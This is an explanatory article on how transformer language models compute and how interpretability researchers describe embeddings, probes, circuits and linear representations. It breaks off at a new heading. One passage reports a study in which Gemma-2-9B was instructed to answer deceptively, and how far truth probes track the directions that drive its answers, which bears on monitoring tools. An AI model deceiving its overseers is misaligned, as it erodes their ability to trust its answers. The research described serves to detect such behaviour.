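# Competing descriptions of what large language models compute internally

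## The arithmetic of a transformer and the levels at which it can be described

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Nearly all such models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A trained transformer consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with the input. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, run the recipe and print every intermediate result. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability use these results to try to work out how a model produces its behaviour.

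Researchers agree on the arithmetic a transformer performs but disagree about how to describe it. They dispute whether some layers are stores of facts, whether a particular set of weights explains an answer, and whether the whole model is a predictor of words or contains something like a model of the world. The arithmetic goes as follows.

### One forward pass

A forward pass is a single run of the model from text to probabilities. It begins with a tokenizer, a program that cuts the text into tokens and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs. Older models added a second vector that encoded the token's place in the text. Most current models encode position later, by rotating some of the vectors inside the attention step (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026,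 *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

From here on each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. If r(0) is the embedding and r(i) the vector after layer i, then

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the layer's attention part and m(i) the output of its feed-forward part. The feed-forward part takes r(i−1) + a(i) as its input, so within a layer attention goes first. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll the equation: the vector after the last layer is the embedding plus the sum of everything that any attention or feed-forward part has added on the way. Interpretability research leans heavily on this, because a sum can be split into contributions.

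Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices and gets three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. The dot product of one position's query with another's key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. The head's result at a position is the weighted sum of the values. With queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the formula is

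softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query or key. A mask removes the scores for later positions, so that no token draws on text that comes after it. A last matrix, the output matrix, carries the result back to the width of the residual stream, and the outputs of all heads in the layer add up to a(i).

Dot products are divided by √d because their typical size grows with √d. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, each product of two entries has variance 1. The dot product is the sum of d such products, so it has variance d and a typical size of √d. Without the division, when d is large, a head would put nearly all its weight on one position from the start of training. *Attention Is All You Need* reports that unscaled dot products did worse than an older scoring method for large d, and that the scaling was introduced to counteract this.

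The query and key matrices of an attention head act only through their product. If x and y are the residual vectors at two positions, written as rows, the score between them before scaling is (xW_Q)(yW_K)ᵀ = x(W_Q W_Kᵀ)yᵀ. The value and output matrices also act only through their product. Each head therefore consists of a QK circuit, which sets how much the head takes from each position, and an OV circuit, which sets what it adds once the attention weights are fixed.

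The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to produce a much longer row of numbers, passes each number through a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original length. A common non-linear function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each number in the longer row, after the non-linear function is applied, is called a neuron.

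After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Both surveys leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each part of a layer. Barez and colleagues argue that for a fixed input the neighbouring matrices can absorb most of it, apart from one scale factor. That factor varies from input to input, so the sum above is slightly idealised. Current models also use variants of the layer's parts, though they still add the outputs to the residual stream. Llama 3, for instance, has gated feed-forward layers, and DeepSeek-V3 sends each token through a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks.

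### The same pass with two tokens and two dimensions

An example model has one layer, one attention head, vectors of length 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens: "the", "cat" and "sat". The prompt is "the cat". The embeddings are (1, 0) for "the" and (0, 1) for "cat". The query, value and output matrices leave vectors unchanged, and the key matrix swaps a vector's two coordinates.

The query at the second position is (0, 1). The key of "the" is (0, 1) and the key of "cat" is (1, 0), so the scores are 1 and 0. Dividing by √2 gives 0.71 and 0. e to the power 0.71 is about 2.03 and e to the power 0 is 1, so the weights are 2.03/3.03 = 0.67 and 1/3.03 = 0.33. The head therefore adds 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.33 × (0, 1) = (0.67, 0.33).

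The feed-forward layer has two neurons, whereas a real one has thousands. Its input is a vector (x₁, x₂). Neuron A computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), multiplies (1, 0) by the result and adds the product to the vector. Neuron B does the same with ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and (−3, 1). If the final vector is (y₁, y₂), the logits are y₁ − y₂ for "the", y₂ − y₁ for "cat" and y₁ + y₂ for "sat".

| Step | Position 1, "the" | Position 2, "cat" |
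|---|---|---|
| Embedding, r(0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Attention weights | 1 on "the" | 0.67 on "the", 0.33 on "cat" |
| Attention output, a(1) | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0.33) |
| r(0) + a(1) | (2, 0) | (0.67, 1.33) |
| Neurons A and B | 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 |
| Feed-forward output, m(1) | (−5, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Final vector, r(1) | (−3, 2) | (1.67, 1.33) |
| Logits for "the", "cat", "sat" | −5, 5, −1 | 0.34, −0.34, 3 |
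| Probabilities | 0.000, 0.997, 0.002 | 0.063, 0.032, 0.905 |

After "the" the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.997, and after "the cat" it gives "sat" 0.905.

### Why the numbers do not settle the matter

Every entry in that table can be inspected, and so can every number in a real model. The computer scientist David Bau called this "an embarrassment of data" in a Persuasion interview, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*. He said that a neuroscientist can spend five years on a handful of neurons, while researchers in his own field can look at billions of neural signals in a few minutes. The hard part is making sense of those signals.

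Neuron A in the toy model equals 1 for any string of these two tokens, because the coordinates of every embedding add up to 1 and so do the attention weights. Someone who looked only at the right-hand column might call it a detector for a finished noun phrase, since it is active after "the cat" and pushes towards a verb. The left-hand column shows the same value, which counts against that reading. But a list of activations can't establish that the neuron is constant for all inputs, because it covers only the inputs that somebody ran.

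Some of the numbers are also arbitrary. One can multiply a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix and make a compensating change to its key matrix, and every score will stay the same even though the queries and keys change (rotary positions restrict which matrices work). Barez and colleagues similarly point out that one can rotate all the axes of the residual stream together, along with the matrices that connect to it, without changing the computation. The neurons of a feed-forward layer can't be rotated this way, because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately. So there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything, whereas a single neuron might.

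### Marr's three levels

Marr (1982), who studied vision, proposed that an information-processing device needs explanation at three levels. The top level, which he called computational theory, covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The middle level, representation and algorithm, covers how the device represents its inputs and outputs and what steps it takes to get from one to the other. The bottom level is the physical implementation.

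A pocket calculator shows the difference between the levels. At the top level, it adds 37 and 5, and the theory of addition holds however anyone writes the numbers. Marr remarked that pocket calculators generally work directly on decimal digits, while general-purpose computers convert to binary, where thirty-seven is 100101, and convert back for display. Both machines perform addition, but they differ at the middle level, which covers how numbers are represented and added. A child who adds from right to left and carries a digit may follow the same algorithm as a cash register, even though the two differ physically, at the bottom level. Marr called the levels only loosely coupled, with a wide choice at each.

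"It adds" and "it switches transistors" are therefore both true of the calculator. But "it works in decimal" and "it works in binary" are competing descriptions, because at most one can be right about how a given machine adds. Sometimes the machine's behaviour shows which one is right. For example, ordinary binary arithmetic on a computer gives 0.30000000000000004 for 0.1 + 0.2, while a decimal calculator gives 0.3.

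These levels also separate two common remarks about language models. "It predicts the next token" belongs to the top level, where Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) place the training objective. "It multiplies matrices" belongs near the bottom. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, their paper, places artificial neurons and their connections at the implementation level, although the chips that run them lie lower still. A table with an entry for every possible prompt would also predict the next token, and video games also multiply matrices. The two remarks are compatible, but neither specifies the algorithm in between, which most of the research tries to identify.

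The calculator analogy is limited because an engineer chose the calculator's algorithm before anyone built the circuit and could tell us what it is, whereas nobody chose the algorithm of a trained network. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, conclude that without further interpretation Marr's middle level applies only trivially, with the vectors as the representations and the forward pass as the algorithm. That description is true but explains nothing. Ku and colleagues add that the lower two levels are harder to separate in neural networks, so a good explanation of a model may span both. The top level can also be disputed. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of human language, whose goal Chomsky took to be structuring thought and Tomasello took to be communication. Still, the levels are useful for finding out whether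 two people who seem to disagree are answering the same question.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

To say anything at the middle level, researchers need names for what a model represents and for the machinery that works on it.

A feature is a property of the input that a model is said to represent, such as "this text is about the Golden Gate Bridge". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word sometimes means the property and sometimes the thing inside the model that represents it, which philosophers have long distinguished as content and vehicle. The vehicle might be a neuron, a direction in the space of activations or something more complicated, and researchers dispute which. Barez and colleagues use "feature" for the vehicle, and require that it both predict the property and causally affect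 behaviour connected with it.

A circuit is a small subgraph of the model's computation that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Its nodes are attention heads, feed-forward layers or features, and its edges are the paths by which one affects another. A well-known example is a group of heads that finds the indirect object needed to complete a sentence, such as "Anna" in "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom handed the keys to".

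A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off a model's activations. Davies and Khakzar give the example of a probe that takes the vectors for "The cat meows for dinner" and returns determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun.

The remaining tools change the activations during a pass, and the toy model is enough to show all three.

- Ablation removes an activation. Set neuron A to zero at the second position, and the probability of "sat" falls from 0.905 to 0.751.
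- Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. On the prompt "cat cat" the head's output at the second position is (0, 1). Put that into the run on "the cat", and "sat" falls only to 0.867.
- Steering adds a vector. Add (−3, 0) to the final vector, and the top prediction becomes "cat", at 0.93.

### Information present and information used

In the earlier patching example, the first coordinate at the second position after the attention step is 0.67 if the preceding word was "the" and 0 if it was "cat", so a probe could distinguish the two cases perfectly. Yet swapping one value for the other barely changes the prediction, and "sat" stays far ahead. A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention.

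Real networks show the same gap. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a grammatical property, such as tense or the number of the subject, with models trained on tasks that did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes how to erase a property, such as part of speech, from the representations of the early language model BERT and then measure how much its word predictions worsen. High probe accuracy did not indicate whether the predictions depended on the property.

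Those results are from small models of an earlier generation. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a larger and more recent model, Gemma-2-9B, which they instructed to answer deceptively when judging factual statements true or false. They decomposed its activations with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They ranked the directions once by how closely each lined up with an existing truth probe (the probe list) and once by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in it. Only about 12% of the top directions were on both lists. Ablating directions on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for an equal number of directions only on the probe list and 1% for random directions.

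But the 27% is the best case. When the researchers ranked the directions on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%. The effect is also not very surprising, since the directions were selected because the answer is sensitive to them. The experiment does show that a probe's weights alone are not enough to identify which directions affect the model's answer, which complicates the use of probes in monitoring tools.

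A component can also affect a model's answer when probes find little information in it, so a weak probe result is poor evidence that the component is idle. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the object positions, although patching those positions no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, probes found little, but patching changed the answer.

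Intervening on a part of a network may show that the part matters without showing what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, therefore distinguish causal relevance from causal role. For example, ablating neuron A hurts the prediction of "sat", but the neuron does not detect noun phrases. Later components can also partly compensate for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies with the input, so the measured effect combines the head's contribution with the response of everything downstream. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what operation a part performs, and deriving from this which quantities should change under an intervention and which should not. This takes much more work than an ablation, and many published claims about components do not meet that standard.

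### Three kinds of disagreement

According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field's working assumptions are that networks hold the variables of their computation as features in their activations, that successive layers combine these features in circuits, and that the circuits together carry out algorithms that people can partly describe. Researchers dispute each of these assumptions, and their disputes are of three kinds.

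Some disputes are about which units to describe. Different researchers explain a behaviour in terms of neurons, directions, attention heads or the geometry of a whole layer. Hu and colleagues would treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide a network, and would judge a division by how well it helps people predict and control the network. If they are right, several of these disputes have no single correct answer.

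Other disagreements are about which algorithm the units carry out. These descriptions can contradict each other, as the decimal and binary descriptions of the calculator do. In principle, we should be able to decide between them with evidence, but two algorithms may give the same output on every input that anyone has tried.

The remaining disagreements are about which everyday words fit the result, such as whether a layer "remembers" a fact, whether a head "looks at" a word, or whether a model "understands" or "only predicts". Two people can accept the same circuit diagram and still disagree about whether a word applies, because they have different criteria for using it. There may also be no suitable word. Barez and colleagues define a concept in a way that doesn't require a natural human description, which allows for computations that a network performs reliably but that no language has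 a name for.

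## Token embeddings and the claim that they hold word meanings

Popular introductions to language models often describe an embedding as a word's meaning, expressed as a point in space. In this description, words with related meanings lie close together, and the direction from one word to another expresses how they are related. The idea goes back to programs of the 2010s that only produced word vectors, and most of the evidence for it concerns those vectors rather than the embedding table of a large language model. GPT-2's table has 50,257 rows, one for each token, and each row has 768 numbers.

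### How counting words produces vectors

The older programs rely on the linguist Zellig Harris's distributional hypothesis, that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. One of them is word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. Its only information about meaning is which words occur near each other in a text. It learns two vectors for each word, w for the word itself and c for the word as a neighbour of other words. In its best-known version, training raises the dot product w·c for pairs that occur near each other. For each of these pairs, the program also draws k random pairs and lowers their dot products.

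Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products this training aims at. Let #(w,c) be the number of times a pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) the totals for each member, and |D| the number of all pairs. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a dot product x into the probability that a pair is real. For one pair, training maximises

#(w,c) · log σ(x) + k · (#(w)#(c)/|D|) · log σ(−x)

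At the maximum the derivative is zero, so #(w,c) · σ(−x) equals k · (#(w)#(c)/|D|) · σ(x). Because σ(x)/σ(−x) = e^x, it follows that

x = log( #(w,c) · |D| / (#(w) · #(c)) ) − log k

The first logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, which compares how often they occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose a corpus has a million pairs, with "cat" as the word in 1,000 of them and "purr" as the neighbour in 200. By chance, they would be expected to occur together 0.2 times. If they occur together 20 times, the ratio is 100 and the PMI is log 100 = 4.6. With k = 5, the dot product should be 4.6 − 1.6 = 3.0.

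Word2vec compresses a large table of word associations into two smaller tables of vectors, without building the large one. Words with similar rows in the association table tend to get similar vectors. This brings "cat" close to "kitten", but it also brings "hot" close to "cold", since people use both words to talk about weather, food and baths.

The derivation assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its best value independently of the others. Real vectors have too few dimensions for this, so training favours accuracy on frequent pairs. When Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on Wikipedia with k = 1, the objective missed its optimum by 31.4% with 100 dimensions and by 7.4% with 1,000.

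A second method, GloVe, fits its vectors directly to the co-occurrence counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) motivated it with the words "ice" and "steam". In their corpus, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while the ratio was 0.085 for "gas" and 0.96 for "fashion". GloVe's dot products approximate logarithms of counts, and subtracting two logarithms gives the logarithm of a ratio. The difference vector "ice" minus "steam" therefore has a higher dot product with "solid" than with "fashion", and a lower one with "gas". This is a reason to expect differences between word vectors to carry information about how the words differ.

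Neither derivation covers the embedding table of a language model. Training adjusts that table together with all the layers above it, and its rows only have to be useful as input to the first layer. Co-occurrence certainly influences the rows, but the PMI formula doesn't apply to them.

### King − man + woman

The best-known evidence for meaningful directions is the equation king − man + woman = queen. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) write that it probably helped make linear representations a prominent idea, which later became the hypothesis that models represent features as directions.

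In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate stands for royalty and the second for gender. If "man" is at (1, 2), "woman" at (1, 5), "king" at (4, 2) and "queen" at (4, 5), then king − man + woman = (4, 5), which is the position of "queen".

With real embeddings, the result hardly ever equals a word's vector exactly, so the usual test picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If "woman" were at (1, 3) instead, the sum would be (4, 3), which has a cosine of 0.98 with "king" and 0.97 with "queen". The test would then pick "king", which is one of the words in the question.

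This answer doesn't appear in most studies because their programs exclude the three input words. The nearest remaining word is "queen", even though the step from "man" to "woman" is only a third as long as the step from "king" to "queen". Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured the effect of this exclusion on results for word2vec vectors. Without it, the nearest word in problems of the form "a is to a* as b is to what?" was b 93% of the time and a* another 5%.

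Ruling out the input words makes a correct answer weaker evidence about the geometry, although Linzen acknowledges that a person solving the puzzle would rule them out too. In one of his vector spaces, the standard method scored 60%. Ignoring a and looking for a word close to both a* and b scored about 31%, and taking the nearest neighbour of b scored about 24%. For plurals, however, the nearest neighbour alone was right 70% of the time, and reversing the offset still gave 45%. The offsets therefore contribute something on average, but for some relations the score mostly reflects how close b is to the correct answer.

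Some relations can't be constant offsets. If adding the same vector to "Chicago" and to "Springfield" gave "Illinois" both times, the two cities would have the same vector. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, also found that these models have limits that follow from the geometry of vector spaces, and that they match human judgements better for some relations than for others.

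The choice of questions matters even more than the choice of baseline. Pennington and colleagues reported 75% for GloVe on the early analogy test, in which questions about capitals make up more than half of the semantic part. In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) built a larger test, BATS, with 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. GloVe trained on their own corpus scored 80.4% on the early test, so worse vectors do not explain its score of 28.5% on BATS. The accuracies below are for a model they built from PMI counts, which did well and poorly on broadly the same relations as GloVe.

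| Relation | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and country | Athens, Greece | 77% |
| Regular plural | student, students | 71% |
| Male and female | actor, actress | 25% |
| Exact synonym | sofa, couch | 16% |
| Animal and young | cat, kitten | 2% |
| Animal and shelter | fox, den | 0% |

Vector subtraction gives the right answer only a quarter of the time even for the male-female relation in "king − man + woman = queen". Gladkova and colleagues leave open whether the vectors lack the harder relations or subtraction is the wrong way to retrieve them.

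### Why cosine similarity can be arbitrary

Embeddings are usually called "close together" when their cosine similarity is high, but in some models training makes these similarities partly arbitrary. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models of the kind that recommend films, which predict by taking the dot product of a user vector and an item vector.

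Rescaling word and context vectors can change the cosine between two words without changing any prediction. For example, if two words are at (2, 1) and (2, −1) and a context is at (1, 3), the dot products with the context are 5 and −1, and the cosine between the words is 3/5 = 0.6. Dividing the first coordinate of every word vector by 4 and multiplying the first coordinate of every context vector by 4 moves the words to (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) and the context to (4, 3). The dot products are still 5 and −1, so every prediction is the same, but the cosine between the words is now −0.6.

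This freedom to rescale the vectors depends on how training penalizes large numbers to prevent overfitting. If the penalty applies only to the products of the two sets of vectors, every such rescaling is an equally good solution. In an extreme case, Steck and colleagues found a solution in which every item has zero similarity to every other item. If the penalty applies to each set separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't change cosines. Steck and colleagues call it an open question whether this unique solution gives a good measure of meaning. Levy and Goldberg had earlier found a related problem when they split one association table into word and context vectors in two ways. The more symmetric split worked much better on semantic tasks, for no clear theoretical reason.

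Steck and colleagues proved their result only for linear models, though they expect similar problems in deep ones. In a transformer, layer normalisation makes each coordinate of a vector depend on the others, so the same rescaling would generally change the output. However, there is separate evidence that cosines mislead in transformers. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosine understates the similarity of frequent words for BERT vectors, compared with human judgements.

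### Is there a smooth space of tokens?

The phrase "a point in space" also suggests that the points lie on a smooth surface, where a small step makes a small change in meaning. The manifold hypothesis is the technical form of this idea. A manifold is a shape that, up close, looks like flat space with the same number of dimensions at every point, as the surface of the Earth looks like a plane.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis by counting how many tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. The count grows roughly as r² on a flat sheet and as r^d in d dimensions, so the slope of log count against log r gives the dimension. Near a point of a manifold, that slope should be constant. If it changes by more than chance allows, the test rejects the hypothesis for that token.

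This happened for about one token in a thousand in each model (68 of 50,257 in GPT-2, 54 of 50,254 in Pythia-6.9B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral-7B and 33 of 32,016 in Llemma-7B). One real break is enough to refute the claim that the whole table lies on a manifold, and the test's failure to reject smoothness at the other tokens does not show that the table is smooth there. The estimated dimension also varies greatly within a model, which is broader evidence against the claim. In Mistral-7B, it is 9 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 220 or more for another quarter.

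The test assumes that the surface doesn't curve too sharply at the distances it uses, which Robinson and colleagues chose by inspecting a sample of tokens. So a rejection means either a break in the surface or a very sharp bend. They also argue that prompts with irregular tokens will get less stable answers. They support this with a theorem about typical transformers under certain conditions, and left testing it on actual answers to future work.

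Many of the irregular tokens are word fragments or can only begin a word. This is a more basic problem for the common description, because a row of the table often doesn't stand for a word. For example, one of these models has the token "aunder", which forms "launder" when it follows an "l", and "launder" means different things for shirts and money.

### The fixed embedding and the hidden states built from it

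The embedding of "bank" is the same in "The river overflowed its bank" and "The cashier locked the bank", so it can't distinguish the two meanings. The layers after the embedding produce new vectors at that position, called hidden states, which can distinguish them. Even in the first layer, attention can add information from "river" in one sentence and from "cashier" in the other.

In a model that generates text from left to right, the hidden state at an ambiguous word can reflect the intended sense only if earlier words indicate it. "He walked to the bank to fish" and "He walked to the bank to borrow money" produce identical hidden states at "bank" in every layer, because the tokens up to that point are the same. The states first differ at "fish" and "borrow". BERT doesn't have this restriction because it uses context from both sides of a word.

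The same reasoning applies to words that the tokenizer splits. When "launder" is split into "l" and "aunder", the embedding table has no vector for the whole word. The position of "l" can't receive information from "aunder", so a vector for the whole word can form at the position of "aunder" at the earliest, after attention has brought in information from "l".

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's hidden states vary with context in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. For words that occur in at least five different contexts, he averaged the cosines between hidden states of the same word. He then subtracted the average cosine between random words, which is about 0.6 in GPT-2's middle layers and almost 1 in its last layer because all the vectors point into a narrow cone. After this correction, the similarity between occurrences of the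 same word fell from lower to upper layers in all three models, and came close to zero at the top of GPT-2. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026), which addresses the narrow-cone problem, proposes a simple check of whether cosine is reliable for a given model.

Ethayarajh also calculated how well a single vector could represent all of a word's hidden states. After a similar correction, the best such vector explained less than 5% of their variance on average, in every layer of every model. The words whose states varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which don't have many senses, so the model is probably not just picking one of several dictionary senses. These words appear in many different contexts, and the hidden state seems to carry a good deal of that context.

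These are small models from 2019 or earlier, and the figures depend on cosine similarity and on a subtraction that matters a lot for GPT-2, where the share without it was about 30%. The vectors also keep some of a word's general meaning. Ethayarajh extracted one vector per word from BERT's first layer, and these vectors matched human similarity ratings better than GloVe's did, scoring 0.315 against 0.194 on one standard test.

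### Whether hidden states lose the prompt

Mixing a word with its context doesn't necessarily erase the exact wording of a prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that under certain conditions no two prompts lead to exactly the same final hidden state at the last token, which means the map from prompts to these states is injective. One might have expected some prompts to become indistinguishable, because attention averages vectors and normalisation discards their length.

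The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. If every part of the model is analytic, meaning that it equals its own power series near every point, then this distance is analytic too. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. Some choice of weights gives the two prompts different final states, so the set of weights that gives them the same state has no volume. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, there are finitely many pairs of prompts, so these sets combined still have no volume. Random initial weights fall outside the combined set with probability 1, and a finite number of ordinary training steps can't compress a region of weights that has volume into it.

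This covers common activation functions such as GELU, but not ReLU, which has a corner at zero. It also assumes initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution. Someone who deliberately gives two tokens the same embedding can produce a collision.

Nikolaou and colleagues then looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts in six models, in about 5 billion comparisons, and found none. The smallest distance between two prompts' states in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62, far above their collision threshold of one millionth. They also wrote a program that reconstructs a prompt from the hidden states of one layer. Starting at the first position, it tries tokens until one produces the matching state, then moves on to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small it made no errors. But it needs the state at every position, so it only has to recover one new token from each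 state. Recovering a whole prompt from the state at the last position alone is possible in principle, but they know of no efficient way to do it.

The result refutes the claim that a transformer's layers must destroy information about the prompt. It is consistent with the fact that the individual parts destroy information about arbitrary vectors. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) likewise states that the parts of a transformer are not one-to-one, but that language models are invertible on the restricted set of inputs they actually receive.

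Injectivity doesn't imply that the model can use everything in the prompt. One could write a whole book as a single number by turning its letters into digits after a decimal point. Different books would get different numbers, but two books that differ only on the last page would get almost the same number, and no ordinary calculation would recover the plot. Similarly, two hidden states can be different but so close that later layers produce nearly the same output from both. In that sense a hidden state may well be a blurred summary, which one can test by changing a detail of the prompt and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

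The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible states, and some prompts must share a state. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, and two real texts may never share a state.

If the last state identifies the whole prompt, then every property of the prompt is in principle present in that state, and a successful probe can show only that a property is easy to read off. The theorem does not bear on descriptions of a model as a compressed copy of its training text, which concern what the weights retain.

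## Concepts as directions or as curved shapes

The word analogies tested whether the difference between two word vectors stays the same from pair to pair. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea from words to anything a model represents, and from the embedding table to the hidden states. Elhage and colleagues popularised the term in 2022 by claiming that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers using the term in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

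In the simplest version, a hidden state is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. If a model has a direction u for "French" and a direction v for "formal", a slightly formal French sentence might produce u + 0.3v, plus contributions from other features. A probe can then measure a feature's strength with a dot product, and a researcher can increase it by adding more of the feature's direction.

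The 2022 wording leaves open whether this holds for every feature. Lee and colleagues credit Smith (2024) with separating a strong form, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, that some of them are. One real counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, but no number of them would refute the weak form. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) instead divide the hypothesis into two claims. They dispute the first, that every feature lies along a line, but keep the second, that a hidden state is a sparse sum, in which only a few of the many possible features are active at once.

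### The causal form and its proof

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) gave the hypothesis a more exact form. They start from counterfactual pairs such as "king" and "queen", which differ in a single concept. Lee and colleagues restate their version as three claims about all the pairs for a concept:

- Subspace: the differences between the members of each pair lie in one shared subspace.
- Measurement: a linear probe can measure the concept.
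- Intervention: adding a steering vector changes the concept.

At the last layer, the first two claims are closely connected. Let h be the final hidden state and g(y) the unembedding vector of token y, so that the logit of y is h·g(y). Softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities depend only on the difference between their logits, which gives

log( P(queen) / P(king) ) = h · ( g(queen) − g(king) )

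The difference between the two unembedding vectors is therefore a probe. If the differences for all gender pairs point the same way, one vector measures gender in every pair.

Changing the concept takes a different vector. Suppose that "queen" minus "king" is (2, 0) and that "roi", the French for "king", minus "king" is (2, 1). Adding (2, 0) to the hidden state raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 4, but it raises those of "roi" over "king" by the same amount. Changing the gender but not the language requires a vector whose dot product with (2, 1) is zero. The vector (1, −2) works, because its dot products with the two differences are 2 and 0, but it points in a very different direction from (2, 0).

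A change of coordinates removes this mismatch. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A and every hidden state by the transposed inverse of A leaves the dot products between them unchanged. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that subtracting a constant vector from all the unembedding vectors also preserves the output probabilities, because it shifts every logit equally. If the rows of A are (1, −2) and (0, 1), the gender difference stays at (2, 0), the language difference becomes (0, 1) and the steering vector (1, −2) becomes (1, 0). The gender and language differences are now at right angles, and the steering vector points the same way as the gender difference.

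Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently, as gender and language can. Their causal inner product measures angles so that such concepts are orthogonal, and they proved that it unifies the three claims. In Llama 2 7B, they found shared directions for gender, plurals, translation from English to French, and the relation between a country and its capital, but not for the relation between a part and its whole.

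One difficulty with this evidence is that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway. The cosine between two of them has a typical size of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B, so a near-right angle between gender and French is weak evidence. Golechha and colleagues also showed that whitening, which rescales a cloud of vectors until it spreads equally in all directions, can make random vectors nearly orthogonal. Lee and colleagues find a similar weakness in a later test of hierarchies, in which "mammal" minus "animal" is at right angles to "animal". Replacing "animal" with a random vector removes the right angle, but only because the random vector is then on both sides of the comparison and has a large dot product with itself. Random vectors don't line up, though, so this objection doesn't explain why the differences for many gender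 pairs point the same way. The subspace claim therefore keeps more of its support than the orthogonality claim.

The proof is also limited to the last layer, where the hidden state meets the unembedding matrix directly. Attention steps and non-linear neurons lie between earlier layers and the output, so the proof does not extend to the layers where researchers usually probe and steer. Yet experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of a model. Lee and colleagues cite a study of behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy in a 28-layer model, where probes and steering worked best at layer 15. They list the mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

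### Storing a feature and reading it out

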